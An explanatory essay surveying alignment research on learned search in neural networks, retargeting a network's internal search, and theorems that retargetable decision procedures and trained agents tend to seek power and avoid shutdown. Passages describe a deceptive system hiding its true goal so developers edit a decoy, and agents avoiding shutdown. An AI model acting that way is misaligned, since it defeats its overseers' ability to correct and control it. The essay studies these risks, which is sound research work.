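With one situation, search is hardly worth having. With ten, it provides 5 of the 12.5 bits. With 20 or more, training uses its whole budget on search, and only the budget limits how much it adds. One more bit of search adds one bit in each of the N situations, and tuning would need N bits to do the same. Training should therefore keep adding search until the next bit takes more than N bits to add.

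The model also implies that more training makes search relatively less important unless the environment becomes more varied as well. If P rises to 400 while N stays at 20, the best x is still 10. The other 300 bits go into tuning, which adds 15 bits per situation, so search now provides only 40% of the total.

Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, some of which greatly affect the result. One assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. If 20 situations needed only two different policies, N would effectively be 2, and the best x would fall from 10 to 1. They admit that N is vague, because there is more than one way to divide an environment into situations. They also assume that f doesn't depend on N, since a search algorithm should look much the same in any environment.

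Another assumption is that a little search needs very few bits. If any search instead needs 60 bits of basic machinery, so that f(x) = 60 + x² whenever x is above zero, then training does better without search when N is 10, and search becomes the better choice only when N reaches 16. The model also treats a bit of search as exactly as useful as a bit of tuning. It limits runtime computation but includes no penalty for using it, and it assumes that training will find the best x if one exists.

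Researchers could test the main prediction by training identical networks on more and more kinds of maze. If the model is right, the networks should rely more on search as the variety increases. If they keep using separate rules no matter how varied the mazes become, at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

### Other reasons to expect search

*Compression* is a separate argument that can apply even when there is only one situation. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network solving one very long maze. If the maze has 10,000 forks with two choices each, storing the route takes 10,000 bits, while a 500-character maze-solving program takes about 4,000. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions would therefore favour a network that could solve other mazes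 too, even though it had seen only one.

Training can favor compact solutions without explicitly rewarding simplicity. A solution that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so a larger share of possible parameter settings implement it, and training is more likely to find one. If compression is why a network learns to search, the network should use the same search machinery in many different cases, and damaging that machinery should make it worse at all of them.

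Search also helps in new situations. Training can change a policy only after something has gone wrong, while a network that searches can adjust immediately. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well might have to learn something like a tree search for this reason. If so, the network should keep most of its ability on problems unlike those in training, and should improve when it has more time to compute. Chess networks that choose moves without any programmed search are a good test of this, and are discussed later.

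Wentworth's recursion argument, that a search can call itself on subproblems, is more about generality than about search. Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* lists it as a reply to its own argument, along with Wentworth's point that some heuristics work for many goals. If recursion is important, the network should reuse one routine with different targets. Finding several separate routines, each with its own built-in goal, would be evidence against the importance of recursion.

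Training a network on data about people might also make it more likely to learn search. Predicting what somebody will do often means working out what they would plan, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can do this could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. If so, a network trained on human writing should be more likely to contain search than a similar network trained on weather records.

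### Reasons to expect learned heuristics instead

Short programs can be very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, which for ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Vendrov uses this method, bogosort, as an extreme example of what is wrong with the compression argument. The usual measure of simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long that program takes to run.

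Deep learning works under different limits. Vendrov describes it as looking for the best approximate answer possible with a fixed amount of computation and memory, for example 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Finishing early has no benefit, but any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. He agrees that training favours simple solutions in some sense, but doubts that it favours short programs strongly enough to make up for this disadvantage.

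In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues already expected that penalizing running time would make search less likely and that extra memory would make it more likely. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They agree with Vendrov that evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce, because evolution has to specify a whole brain through a limited amount of DNA, while training sets each of a network's weights directly.

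Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. Such mazes have no good shortcuts, so search takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and the preference for simplicity could be enough to make networks learn it. On his account, networks should learn to search in random mazes but rely on a diffuse mixture of heuristics in most realistic settings. Showing that he was wrong would therefore take a clear case of search in a task with plenty of useful shortcuts, since he already expects search in networks that solve random mazes.

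Reachability is a different obstacle. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find an excellent solution if all the nearby ones are bad. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before any of it helps. For example, proposing plans does little for a network that can't judge them. If this is a serious obstacle, search should appear late and suddenly in training, or not at all. But search might also develop gradually, because comparing two moves by their immediate results is already useful, and looking one move further ahead improves on that.

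A final argument is that even if networks search, the search may contribute little to their skill. Suppose there are about a million possible plans, so picking out the best one takes about 20 bits. If a network's learned heuristics produce four good plans and the network then compares them, the comparison contributes only 2 bits and the heuristics contribute the other 18. The network would be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but nearly all of its skill would come from the heuristics. Removing the comparison should then make the network only slightly worse, and giving the comparison a new objective would only change which of the same four plans it picked.

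## Whether the target can be separated from the search

How hard it is to give a searching system a new objective depends on how the system represents the old one. For example, a delivery robot works along a corridor with five places, spaced one minute apart in this order: the library, the stairwell, the loading dock, the hall and the clinic. It collects parcels at the dock and takes them to the clinic. Its owners now want it to take them to the library instead.

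### Four ways to hold an objective

An objective is easiest to change when it is an *argument*, an input that a planning program receives each time it runs. The robot's planner returns "hall, clinic" as the route from the dock to the clinic. If the owners replace "clinic" with "library", the planner returns "stairwell, library" using the same code and map.

A *scoring function* is nearly as easy to change. The robot's software proposes several trips, scores them and picks the best. Suppose a trip earns 10 points if it ends at the clinic and loses 1 point per minute. If the clinic and the library are each two minutes away, going to the clinic scores 8 and going to the library scores −2. Replacing "clinic" with "library" in the rule swaps the two scores, so the robot goes to the library.

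Changing the scores sends the robot to the library only if a trip there is among the proposals. Software that learned from thousands of clinic deliveries might propose only trips through the hall, because no other trip ever scored highest. Under the new scoring rule, stopping in the hall scores −1 and continuing to the clinic scores −2, so the robot would drive to the hall and stop. To get it to the library, the owners would have to change the proposals as well as the scores.

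With a *learned value function*, the robot estimates the reward still to come from each place. If it learned from the same points, the clinic has a value of 10, the hall 9, the dock 8, and so on down the corridor. At each step the robot compares the neighbouring places and moves to the one with the higher value, which is a very short search.

These numbers mix the goal with facts about the building. If a new fire door makes the walk between the stairwell and the dock take 3 minutes, the stairwell's value falls to 5 and the library's to 4, although the goal is still the clinic. The mixing also makes the goal hard to edit. Suppose somebody gives the library a value of 10 and the clinic a value of 0. From the dock, the robot still prefers the hall, at 9, to the stairwell, at 7. From the hall it turns back, because the dock's 8 is higher than the clinic's 0. It then goes back and forth forever.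 A correct edit changes four of the five numbers:

| | Library | Stairwell | Dock | Hall | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is the clinic | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Only the two ends edited | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal is the library | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

If the rewards changed, a program with a map could recalculate the values immediately, but a robot that learned them by trial and error would have to make more trips.

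Finally, the robot might have no stored preference for the clinic. Suppose it looks for any door with a parcel shelf, tries the right-hand side of the corridor before the left, and uses the stairwell only as a last resort. The clinic and the library both have shelves, but the robot always picks the clinic because of the order in which it looks. Making it look left first wouldn't change its choice, since it would skip the stairwell and then turn right. To redirect it, the owners would have to find and change both rules, and in a larger building there might be hundreds. This robot is awkward for the 2019 definition because it searches and represents a criterion, but that criterion doesn't explain why it goes to one door and not the other.

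A system can represent its objective in more than one way. For example, a planner might take its destination, say a clinic, as an argument but decide where to look first using a stored estimate of the distance to that clinic. If the argument were changed to a different destination, the stored estimate would still guide the search toward the clinic.

### Wentworth's proposal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes to align AI systems, or get them to pursue what people intend, by changing the target of a search inside them. Wentworth notes that people often describe a complicated alignment scheme and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, which reveal what a network's internals do. Wentworth argues that anyone with such tools could skip the scheme and "Just Retarget the Search".

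The proposal assumes that some version of natural abstraction holds, so that the system has an internal concept of something people would want as its target. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, and *corrigibility* (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose internal search that can take different goals.

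Developers would then identify the concept, identify the search, and either set the search's input to that concept or rewire the search to aim at it. In the robot, they would find the internal activity that represents the library, find the planner, and give the planner that activity as its destination.

Wentworth thinks developers would probably have to build the target from the system's own concepts, since the system might not have a single concept that matches it. They would need experiments to learn which targets the system can express, and he guesses that "user intention" is more likely to work than "human values". He also thinks they would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't develop first.

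He claims that the method would completely remove the *inner alignment problem*, the possibility that the mesa-objective differs from the objective used in training. Developers would set the mesa-objective directly instead of depending on training to produce the right one. This follows only if what they set actually steers the system. Flint's square-root program has a line labelled as the objective that plays no part in the calculation, and editing a similar unused representation in a network would not change the network's behaviour.

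The method leaves open the *outer alignment problem*, which is choosing the right target. Wentworth wouldn't want to use it on a superintelligence as described, because aiming such a system at not quite the right target could be disastrous. He would like a target that fails gracefully. *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly accounts of his research strategy, adds a useful distinction about what "not quite right" means. Let U(x) be how good option x really is, and let V(x) be how good the system's objective rates it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the system picks the option x with the highest V, and x\* is the best option in reality, then

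U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(x\*) − ε ≥ U(x\*) − 2ε

If the objective is off by at most ε for every option, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so a small error does little harm. The danger is an objective that is accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere. In Wentworth's example, a Soviet nail factory makes useless thumbtacks when planners judge it by the number of nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they judge it by weight. A powerful search is good at finding the cases where its objective is wrong, so testing a target on ordinary cases would not be enough.

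Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail. He replies that such a failure would probably also ruin many of the complicated schemes, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply offers little reassurance because it depends on dangerous intelligence requiring such a search, and Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary for the behaviour they worry about.

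### Finding the right concept

The first step may be harder than it sounds, even if natural abstraction is broadly true. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system's concepts could match what people care about but be very fuzzy. Developers might also pick out the wrong concept. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) raises the problem of telling whether some activity represents human flourishing or a person saying the words "human flourishing". It could also be hard to tell whether activity represents the library or the sign on its door.

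In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth writes that a solution would need a translation between the network's concepts and people's concepts that stays accurate in new situations. Researchers often treat single neurons, or directions in a network's internal activity, as the units that represent concepts, but these usually turn out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers have picked units that are easy to measure, and that they need a theory to identify the units the network actually uses. In *The Plan* (2025), he writes that the question of how networks represent the structure of the world is still wide open.

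One reader of *The Plan* (2025) doubted that better theory would be enough, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, and an AI with a different kind of mind might not find them natural. This objection is much weaker for a target like "do what this user means", which requires the AI to model people but not to share their values. However, that target still involves fuzzy human concepts.

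### Shah's two architectures

Rohin Shah, commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, called retargeting an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works and found the arguments for it weak. He also thought such a search would be too inefficient, since a model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of its skill would then lie in generating them. If the generator learned to serve the old goal, changing the goal used to compare plans would achieve little, as with the robot that stops in the hall.

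Wentworth answered that search doesn't have to work by proposing and checking whole plans, and gave A\* as an example. Shah replied that A\* has the same difficulty, because anyone who changes its goal must also change its heuristic. Wentworth responded that relaxation can produce a heuristic for a new goal automatically. Shah then suggested that they might be imagining different systems, and described two.

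In one of them, the entire system is a single search. It has a simplified model of the world, a set of high-level actions, a way to predict what each action leads to, and one goal function. Whenever it receives an input, it runs A\* from its current situation and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. This system clearly has a mesa-objective. However, it only searches for one goal, and Shah saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. For example, a heuristic that speeds up clinic deliveries improves the training score even if it is useless for library deliveries, because the robot never makes library deliveries during training.

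Suppose the robot's goal changes from the clinic to the library, but its stored estimates are still the distances to the clinic, 1 for the hall and 3 for the stairwell. A\* starts at the dock and searches the hall and the clinic before it tries the stairwell. It still finds the library, but in a large building it might first search everything around the clinic. A\* also no longer guarantees the shortest route, because the old estimates can be too high. The stairwell's estimate is 3, but the stairwell is only 1 minute from the library.

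Shah's other system uses search as a subroutine. One part of the system comes up with useful subgoals and turns them into search problems with suitable heuristics. The subroutine solves each problem, and the system carries out the solution. Because the subroutine handles many different subgoals in normal use, training favors keeping it flexible. But the subgoals come from the first part. If developers redirected one search to the library, the robot would go there, and the first part would then pick the next destination as before. Shah thought most of the alignment work would lie in that part. Developers could instead extract the subroutine and use it alone, but they might then have to design its heuristics by hand.

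Each architecture therefore lacks something that retargeting needs. When a search is built around one goal, its target is clear, but there is little reason to expect it to work well for another. A search subroutine can work well for many targets, though none of them need be the goal of the whole system, a point Shah made when he asked what the mesa-objective of such a system would be.

### Changing only the outermost call

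Wentworth said he was imagining roughly the system with a subroutine, but with two important changes. The search would generate its own heuristics or take them from a library of general-purpose ones. It would also produce many of the subgoals by calling itself on parts of a problem. Developers would then need to retarget only what he called the "outermost call", the search for the overall goal, which starts all the other searches.

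Suppose the robot's overall goal is to get a parcel to the clinic. It might call the same search to find a charger and again to get through a locked door. If developers replaced the target in every call with "parcel at the library", the robot could never plan how to charge, because the call meant to find a charger would return a plan for delivering the parcel. If they replaced only the target in the outermost call, the robot could still set subgoals such as charging and opening doors whenever these helped it get the parcel to the library.

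The reply answers Shah's question about who picks the subgoals, as long as the search picks them. The reply also depends on there being an outermost call that controls most of what the system does. If a reflex sends the robot to charge whenever its battery is low, no search picked that destination, and changing the overall goal leaves the reflex in place. The overall goal must be in a form that developers can replace, and the search must be able to make good heuristics for the new goal. Developers also have to tell the outermost call apart from the inner ones, which may be difficult if the same parts of the network carry out all of them.

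Before he heard this reply, Shah also asked why gradient descent wouldn't have already replaced the part that picks goals with the concept of reward, if developers could put a fixed concept there and still have a capable system. Wentworth didn't answer this directly. One possible answer is that training might do that. The system would then have a permanent overall goal, its mesa-objective, and developers would have only that goal to replace. But training would again favour heuristics suited to that goal, at least at the top level, so the search might handle a new overall goal badly even if it handled new subgoals well.

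After the reply about the outermost call, Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly have this architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a minor role, and he was unsure where concepts would be in such a system. The exchange shows that the proposal is coherent for one kind of system, but it provides no evidence that training produces systems of that kind.

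A reader of *The Plan* (2025) later returned to the same difficulty, arguing that a mind's values are usually spread messily through it, with no clean division between what it values and what it understands. The reader accepted that many minds can aim a search at some problem for a few minutes, but denied that they therefore have a separate ultimate goal that somebody could replace. Another reader replied that any system that solves many problems with the same machinery, for instance by breaking them into subproblems, must be able to redirect that machinery easily, and that someone with access to the process might be able to redirect it too. This seems right about the machinery, but it doesn't show that one overall goal controls the system's long-run behavior.

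Neither Wentworth nor Shah has changed his mind much. *The Plan* (2025) still includes retargeting the search in Wentworth's typical successful outcome, though he wrote two years earlier that the method depends on general-purpose search turning out to be common in trained systems. Shah stood by his position when someone suggested that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models had undermined it. He sees a large difference between a model that does better by thinking longer and one with an explicit goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform society will have such a goal, and is uncertain about superintelligence. But he agrees that people can easily redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the program that scores their answers.

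### Weak tools, hidden goals and lost skill

Shah also prefers methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge and can point out problems with each other. Even a debater that can show only that certain neurons are active could warn that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Such evidence does not help with retargeting, because developers need to know exactly what to change.

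One commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggested a halfway option for developers who can read a search's target but can't safely edit it. They could restart training with different settings until the right target appears. They might not have to finish each run, since the target might settle early. This would take far more compute than an edit, but it would give the system a chance to learn heuristics suited to the target it ends up with. It still depends on tools that can read the target correctly.

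A deceptive system might hide its goal, making it impossible to separate the target from the search. Developers could then retarget a decoy while the real goal stayed in place. One proposed defence is to run interpretability tools almost continuously from the start of training, to detect a goal before the system can hide it. That would be expensive, and it would fail if the system learned to hide its goal before the tools could detect it.

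Even a successful edit could leave a system much less capable than its competitors. The commenter who raised the example of Stockfish and pawns expected specialized heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted system could fall far behind one that kept its original goal. Another commenter expected less competition and thought that developers with such good tools could probably retarget all the systems that matter, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. How much efficiency they would lose is partly an empirical question, and later experiments that change a network's goal are relevant to it.

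### Systems with a planner by design

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies possible brain-like AI designs, pointed out that retargeting could also work on a system whose programmers built in a planner, not just on one that learned to search through training. Such a system would learn a model of the world and a value function that rates possible plans. Developers could then find a concept in the world model and set its value very high or very low. The programmers would already know where the planner is, which removes one of Wentworth's three steps.

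*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that Byrnes expects a system's beliefs and desires to be in two separate, though connected, learned structures, while Wentworth expects one larger structure that contains both. If Byrnes is right, the separation makes it easier to know where to edit, but someone would still have to find the right concept in hard-to-read structures. He adds that a system's own intentions may be especially hard to locate, because researchers can show a network pictures of a library and see which neurons become active, but they have no similar way to show it one of its own intentions.

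The new desire also has to last. In Byrnes's design, a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the value function to predict reward. If the robot's owners raise the value of the library but the robot still earns points only at the clinic, it will gradually learn to prefer the clinic again. Byrnes suggests turning this learning off or, more realistically, limiting it so that the new desire can't fade and no other desire can become as strong. He thinks the system could still be very capable, because it could keep learning about the world and planning with what it learns.

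However, learning about the world can change the target too. A concept is a bundle of associations, and those associations shift as a system learns more. "The library" is clear enough while the books and the librarian are in one room. If the books move to the basement and the librarian to the third floor, the robot has to decide which of them its goal refers to, even though nobody has changed the goal. Wentworth hopes that natural abstractions will stay stable through changes like this. Byrnes expects the problem to be much worse for concepts such as human flourishing, especially once an AI system can create situations that nobody has encountered before. People can consult their own moral feelings about a new case, but an AI system without similar feelings would have only the associations it had learned. By 2025 this problem had made Byrnes more pessimistic about the approach than he was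 when he proposed his own version in 2023.

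## A theorem about retargetable decision procedures

Changing the target of a search inside a network requires knowing how the network works. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a kind of retargetability that doesn't depend on internal structure. They treat a decision procedure as a function from a parameter to a choice, and study how the choice changes when the parameter is rearranged. This makes one version of Flint's informal notion precise enough to prove theorems about.

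Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem compares two sets of outcomes. If a procedure is retargetable from the first set to the second, then most settings of its parameter make it favour the second. The second set is usually larger, and an agent often has to stay active and keep its options open to reach it, so they describe the result as a tendency to seek power.

### Pac-Man and the ghost

Their first example is a simplified position in Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts kill the player. If Pac-Man goes left, he dies immediately. If he goes right, he can end the game at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the program controlling him assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order, and always picks the ending with the highest utility. There are six possible orders:

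| Order | Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man dies under two of the six orders and survives under the other four. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns order 1 into order 3 and order 2 into order 4. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns order 1 into order 5 and order 2 into order 6. Each order that leads to death is therefore matched with two that lead to survival, and no survival order is matched twice.

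### The definitions and the proof

The parameter is θ, which in this example is the list of three utilities, and Θ is the set of parameters that the procedure accepts. A permutation φ rearranges the entries of θ to give φ·θ. The *orbit* of θ contains every accepted parameter that rearranging θ can produce:

```
Orbit(θ) = { φ·θ : φ is a permutation } ∩ Θ
```

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here {death} and {cherry, apple}. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks something in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

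```
f(A | θ) > f(B | θ)   implies   f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)
```

In words, the same rearrangement always works: whenever the procedure favours A, applying φ to its parameter makes it favour B.

A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if every orbit has n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions for any θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each φᵢ·θ makes the procedure favour B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is in Θ.
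3. Two different permutations never give the same result, even when they start from different parameters that favour A. In symbols, φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ also favours A.

The theorem, number 3.6 in the paper, states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

```
(number of parameters favouring B)  ≥  n × (number favouring A)
```

To prove the theorem, suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. Because φ₁ is a permutation, it maps them to k distinct parameters. By the first two conditions, these are all accepted parameters that favour B. The same is true of φ₂ and the rest, and by the third condition none of their results overlap, so at least n × k parameters favour B. For Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the four survival orders.

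The third condition is necessary. Suppose a procedure chose death in orders 1, 4 and 6 and survival in orders 2, 3 and 5. Swapping death with the cherry would turn every death order into a survival order, and so would swapping death with the apple. But both swaps lead to the same three survival orders, so there are only as many survival orders as death orders, not twice as many.

Comparisons that hold under "most" parameters can also form a cycle. Suppose that under three parameters, option X scores 1, 2 and 3, option Y scores 3, 1 and 2, and option Z scores 2, 3 and 1. X beats Y under two of the three parameters, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. The theorem compares one pair of sets at a time and doesn't rank all the outcomes.

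### Procedures that pass without being easy to aim

The program that maximizes utility is twofold retargetable from death to survival. So is a program that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three endings at random. It survives with probability 2/3 whatever its parameter is, so it never favours death. The definition constrains a procedure only when it favours A, which here is death, so the random program meets it automatically. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a random chooser is retargetable only "trivially". It is even million-fold retargetable, but the theorem's inequality is then just that six is at least a million times zero.

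A program that always picks death is not retargetable from death to survival, because no rearrangement of its utilities changes what it does. But a program that always picks the cherry does count as retargetable, for the same reason as the random chooser, even though changing its utilities could never make it pick anything else.

The definition can also exclude a system that is easy to aim. The maximizer isn't retargetable in the other direction, from survival to death, because four orders favour survival and no permutation can turn them into the two that favour death. Yet anyone who wants Pac-Man to die can give death a utility of 10. Aiming a system takes only one parameter that produces the desired result, while the definition requires one rearrangement that works on every parameter favouring A.

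The property therefore shows that some rearrangement of the parameter can remove a procedure's tendency to choose A. It doesn't show that the procedure searches, represents an objective or is good at reaching what it chooses. The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. In another of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1. Although this procedure works like rolling a die, it is fivefold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers.

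Because the definition is so loose, the theorem covers many kinds of agent. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it applies to any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as B contains n copies of A, which roughly means that A's outcomes can be matched with n separate groups of outcomes in B. A program that picks the option with the *lowest* utility therefore also survives in four of the six orders. So the result does not depend on an agent being rational or optimizing well.

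Ties can make the result less impressive. Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. He always survives in the two orders that give death a utility of 0. In the other four orders, death and one fruit both qualify, so he dies half the time. He is never more likely to die than to survive under any order, and the theorem holds, but he dies a third of the time across the six orders.

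### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which made the game notoriously hard for learning algorithms.

The analysis starts with the player's five possible first actions. A contains only one of them, going down the ladder. A program that picks the action with the highest reward is fourfold retargetable from A to the other four actions. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for a simple learner that has 100 trials to learn what each action earns. It usually repeats the action that looks best, but explores with probability ε. It ends up choosing the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is 99.4% if ε is 0.2. The proof treats this probability as practically 1, so it needs a learner that explores enough.

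The next question is whether the player leaves the first room. Suppose a reward function gives a separate number to every possible screen, and a planner acts so that the screen after 1,000 steps is the one with the highest number it can reach. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves, since there are more rooms, items and scores to display. If leaving made a million screens possible and staying made only a thousand possible, the planner would be 1,000-fold retargetable from staying to leaving. The main text gives a semi-formal argument that the planner is retargetable in this way, and an appendix gives a proof that assumes leaving makes more screens possible.

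A planner that picks a random final screen usually leaves too. This is different from pressing random buttons, because the theorem's random chooser can already reach whatever it picks.

Realistic reward functions don't assign a separate value to every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that depends only on how many items of each kind the player holds at the end. The first room has a key, while the swords, torches and amulets are elsewhere. If each kind of item has a different positive value, the key is the most valuable in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and an item outside the room is the most valuable in the other 18. They prove that the ratio is at least three to one in favour of leaving the room when a planner maximizes this reward.

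The argument about learning algorithms is less formal. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so it never picked up the first key. Changing what the items are worth can't affect an algorithm that never collects any, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. They compare it with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm stays for the key because the key is worth more, swapping the two values will make it leave for the sword. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still.

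From this they speculate that more impressive learning and planning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, partly because a useful algorithm has to work for many tasks. The idea is plausible for algorithms that learn from reward, since an algorithm can't be redirected to something it never discovers. However, they didn't test it by permuting the rewards and measuring how the trained players changed. The formal property also isn't a good measure of skill, because the program that always picks the cherry fully satisfies it.

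### Retargetable training and fixed policies

In the learning examples, θ is the reward function used in training, and the decision procedure is the whole training process. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. Developers redirect a player from the key to the sword by changing the reward and training again.

The finished player may be as fixed as the painted road signs, which aren't retargetable even though the process of planning and painting them is. Similarly, training could produce a key-seeking network from one reward and a sword-seeking network from another, even if neither network contains a search or a goal that anyone could replace.

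The theorem therefore doesn't support Wentworth's claim that trained networks contain a retargetable search. One could apply it to a trained network by treating the network's prompt, or a goal represented inside it, as the parameter, but one would first have to show that rearranging that parameter changes the network's choices in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli do speculate, citing a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, that a highly capable trained agent may optimize goals that it represents internally. They also speculate, by analogy with human reward circuitry, that different rewards would produce different goals.

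### What the authors say it does not prove

Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. An aligned agent might gain power for good reasons. For example, a mapping robot might avoid being switched off so that it can finish the map its owners want. The decision procedure might not be retargetable, or it might be retargetable only over immediate actions, which they consider less worrying and less useful.

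They also warn in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, because a trained network need not try to get reward. Turner has since been more critical, saying that a 2021 theorem about optimal policies, published with other colleagues, strongly encourages mistaking reward for a trained agent's goal. Turner thinks the 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser extent, but is still informative about agents that choose according to outcomes they care about.

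Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticizes a different kind of counting argument, that training will probably produce deceptive systems because there are more ways to be deceptive than honest. The essay doesn't retract the theorem, whose proof is valid. But both arguments assume that training is likely to produce whatever is most numerous, and that assumption needs to be justified.

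### From most parameters to likely behaviour

The theorem counts parameters without weighting them by probability. Suppose Pac-Man's developers choose orders 1 and 2 with probability 40% each and the other four with probability 5% each. Survival is still best in four of the six orders, but Pac-Man dies 80% of the time. We can infer "probably" from "for most parameters" only if the parameters in an orbit are about equally likely.

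Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this objection mainly against the 2021 theorem, but expects many of the points to apply to its successors. In one example, a person could help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value. The person still isn't law-abiding by luck, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Thorstad argues that a reasonably good training process wouldn't either.

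This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. The objection leaves open how good training is, and Thorstad's confident claim that a superintelligent system would learn suitable values needs its own evidence. The theorem might still be useful as a warning about what could happen when developers have little control over which goal a system learns.

The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If any of three ghosts could kill Pac-Man, and his utility function treated these as different endings, there would be three deaths and two fruits. If all five had different utilities, a death would be best in 72 of the 120 possible orders, so the maximizer would die in most of them.

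Thorstad makes a similar point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. If they would, developers could easily make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. If agents would instead stay out because its states are much alike, the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents do. A defender could reply that only outcomes that differ in ways agents are likely to care about should count, but the theorem includes no criterion for identifying them.

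The theorem also uses "power" in a different sense from the ordinary one. In the 2021 theorem, a state's power is how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions. Even an agent trying to save whales would do better with more options. As Thorstad argues, showing that an agent would keep its options open, or even avoid shutdown, does not by itself show that it would take control away from humanity.

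### An extension to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the argument. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They consider only *training-compatible* goals, those for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals.

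The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so rearranging their rewards doesn't change what was optimal in training. The rearranged goal is therefore still compatible with training.

Suppose shutting down is optimal and earns a reward of r once. Suppose the agent could instead keep returning to some state s that earns q per visit, for a total of V × q after discounting for delay. If V is greater than 1, r must be greater than q, because otherwise returning to s would be better. Swapping the two rewards makes returning to s worth V × r and shutting down worth only q, so the agent does not shut down.

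Each state that the agent can revisit often enough provides its own swap. With n such states, the 2022 theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties, so nine states would give at least 90%. The number of states that qualify depends on how much the agent discounts the future. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies when it is 10 steps away (V is about 3.9) but not when it is 30 steps away (V is about 0.5).

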